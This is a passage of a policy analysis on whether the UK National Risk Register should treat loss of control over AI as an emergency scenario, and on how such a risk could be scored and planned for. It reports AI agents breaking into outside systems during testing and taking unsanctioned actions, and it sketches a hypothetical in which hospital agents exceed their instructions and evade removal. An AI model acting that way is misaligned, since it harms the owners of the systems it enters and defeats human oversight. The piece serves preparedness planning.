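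The guide leaves out the attack on police systems, and the press release leaves out three of the others. The official figure of seven new risks adds up if the 2025 edition had 89 risks, since 89 plus seven minus one is 95. But Chapter 4 of that edition had only 88 entries, and 88 plus eight minus one is also 95. So all eight could be new, with the official figure based on the old total of 89. Or officials may have counted one of the eight as a change to an existing risk.

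None of the eight is about AI itself. The 2025 edition had no emergency entry on AI either, so the 2026 edition almost certainly has none. The UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

The government now connects AI to specific emergencies, which it did not do in 2025. In the guide, it explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. The press release links the new cyber entries to the rapid spread of AI. Risk owners must now also give evidence of how AI affects the emergencies they assess.

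Readers still can't tell how much AI affects the scores. The new scenarios for attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The 2025 edition gave the same scores to cyber attacks on infrastructure as a group.

Digital resilience failure is the closest of the new entries to an AI emergency. This is an outage that could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, and many smartphones would stop working. It scores 4 for both likelihood and impact on the 2026 matrix, but the scores are very uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the likelihood could be anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic.

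### The case against a separate entry

Officials already plan for consequences that many emergencies share. If an AI system disabled phone networks and payments, people would need much the same help as if a faulty software update had disabled them. The digital resilience scenario may therefore cover most of what an out-of-control AI system could do to essential services.

This argument has limits, because the government does separate emergencies by cause when it finds this useful. For example, the 2026 edition has one entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and another for other kinds of disruption to it.

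A second objection is that AI mostly worsens risks already on the list. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, warned in November 2026 that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to its *Cyber chief*, AI would find and exploit longstanding weaknesses that organisations have left open by underinvesting in technology. The officials who assess attacks on water companies already know how those companies work. A separate team assessing "AI attacks on water" would duplicate their work and might count the same event twice.

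This objection seems right for deliberate misuse of AI. It is much weaker for a loss of control, because none of the existing cyber scenarios involves a system that acts without an attacker directing it. The duty on risk owners doesn't fill this gap either. It covers only the emergencies they already assess, so an emergency that starts with the AI system itself could have no owner.

The last objection is that officials have too little evidence to score a loss of control. The House of Lords Library described high uncertainty about how likely such incidents are, what form they would take and when they might happen. But wide uncertainty evidently doesn't keep a risk out of the register. The government published a score for digital resilience failure even though the top of its likelihood range is at least 25 times the bottom. The comparison isn't exact, because the government had the CrowdStrike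 outage to learn from.

### The case for a separate entry

The strongest reason for an entry is that a loss of control would need a different response, which the government has accepted as grounds for adding a scenario. Responders would have to find every running copy of a system, stop it and confirm that it had stopped. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that most of the leading models are developed by firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's legal reach. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so even the developer could not switch off every copy.

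Some of this overlaps with ordinary cyber defence, since responders to a ransomware attack also isolate infected machines. But they do not usually depend on an AI company abroad to tell them what the software can do and how to stop it. Planners would need to know beforehand whom to call at that company and whether the government could compel it to act.

An entry would also give the risk a lead department. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) says that the department leading on a risk must make sure plans for response and recovery exist. It lists AI under longer-term challenges and promises to "explore" the problems AI could cause, which is a much looser commitment than a lead department has for a flood or a power cut.

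However, an entry does not guarantee a good plan, as the government's pandemic influenza planning showed when Covid-19 arrived. A loss-of-control entry would help little if officials described the damage in detail but assumed that someone could turn the system off.

### Trying to score a loss of control

The government has not published a score for a loss of control. The worked example below tests whether its method could produce one, and is not an official assessment.

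A risk owner would first have to choose how severe the scenario should be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three levels. A "deviation" causes some harm, but too little to count as a national event in the United States. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

The bounded level fits the register best. A deviation would be too small. A permanent catastrophe would leave the entry's recovery section empty and would probably be too unlikely to count as a reasonable worst case. A suitable scenario might involve AI agents that run appointments and supplies for many hospitals. The agents exceed their instructions, get into other systems and keep operating for a week while staff try to remove them.

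Likelihood is harder to assess. Under the method for malicious risks, assessors could estimate an AI agent's capability and its targets' vulnerability, but there would be no human intent to estimate. The nearest substitute is a model's tendency to act against its operators' intentions, which AISI already studies. That tendency can vary with the task and the safeguards, so a test result may not hold where the model is used, such as in a hospital.

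The method for accidents relies on data and modelling, but the record of incidents relevant to a loss of control over AI is short. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

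AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of agents powered by one model from each company between 25 and 28 July. It found no real-world harm from these actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

These incidents show that agents can cross boundaries and reach other people's systems, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. The testers were running difficult cyber security tasks, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and nobody has published a comparable count for agents doing routine work. Agents doing routine work may be less likely to break into anything, but there are many more of them.

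When there is no record of past events, assessors can ask experts. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which 64 experts in AI and governance used the UK's method to assess five AI threats to Australia. They put the chance of a harmful loss of control within five years at 10–20%, which would score 4 on the UK's likelihood scale. The study describes the risk as comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence.

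The experts' 10–20% estimate was for an event that caused more than nine deaths or over $20 million in economic cost, which is near the bottom of impact level 2 on the UK scale. If most of that probability comes from smaller events, an event as destructive as a pandemic is less likely than the figure suggests. The UK method would require the probability of the chosen scenario, which the experts did not estimate.

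The choice of category also affects the score. If the underlying rate is constant, a 10–20% chance over five years is roughly a 4–9% chance over two years. The same risk would score 4 as an accident, but 3 or 4 if officials assessed it over the two-year period used for malicious risks. The UK government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly than other risks. This reasoning applies to AI too, so a two-year estimate based on capability, tendency and vulnerability would make more sense than either existing method.

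The owner could base the impact score on existing scenarios. The hospital example would have similar effects to the ransomware attack on health and care, and a wider incident would be closer to the digital resilience failure scenario. An impact score of 4, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 5, would be defensible.

The exercise gives a loss of control a likelihood of 3 or 4 and an impact of around 4, with low confidence in both. This would place it close to digital resilience failure on the matrix. The government should not use such rough scores to decide whether AI deserves more money than flood defences, but they are good enough to justify writing a plan.

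### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026, the government announced that it had started to write an emergency scenario for a loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and would set up a specialist capability for major incidents. They are working with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Narayan did not say which body would lead the response.

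The government also extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. This should help against both human attackers and AI agents outside human control, since they can exploit the same flaws.

The Cabinet Office justified the new planning by saying that a major incident involving AI agents could develop "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It did not publish evidence for this, and the claim is too broad, because the UK already plans for a failure of the electricity transmission system, which would cut power to the whole country at once, and for a pandemic, which would spread across the world.

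The claim is more convincing when applied to what happens after an incident starts. If engineers close off an AI agent's first way in, the agent might look for another, unlike a power failure. Many copies of an agent can also work at the same time, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so an incident could reach several organisations before any of them understood what was happening. None of the test incidents caused harm on the scale of a national emergency, so the concern is plausible but untested. It is still a good reason to plan beforehand, because officials would have little time to agree on roles once an incident had begun.

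The Cabinet Office added that responding would require new expertise and capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that existing scenarios are enough. If an AI incident needs a response that the government cannot yet provide, it meets the government's test for a separate scenario.

The other main proposal concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said the government was considering how the law could better protect these services against loss of control, including how organisations could identify and report near misses. Such reports would supply some of the evidence missing from the scoring exercise, namely how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use and how often somebody stops them in time.

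A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected to the breadth of a new clause in the bill, which would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The powers would have to reach abroad to cover most of the leading developers, but the UK might struggle to enforce them against a company with no presence in the country.

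The details will depend on consultation with industry and on secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting as missing. Until a reporting duty takes effect, officials who want to score a loss of control will have to rely on expert judgement, laboratory tests and whatever companies choose to disclose.
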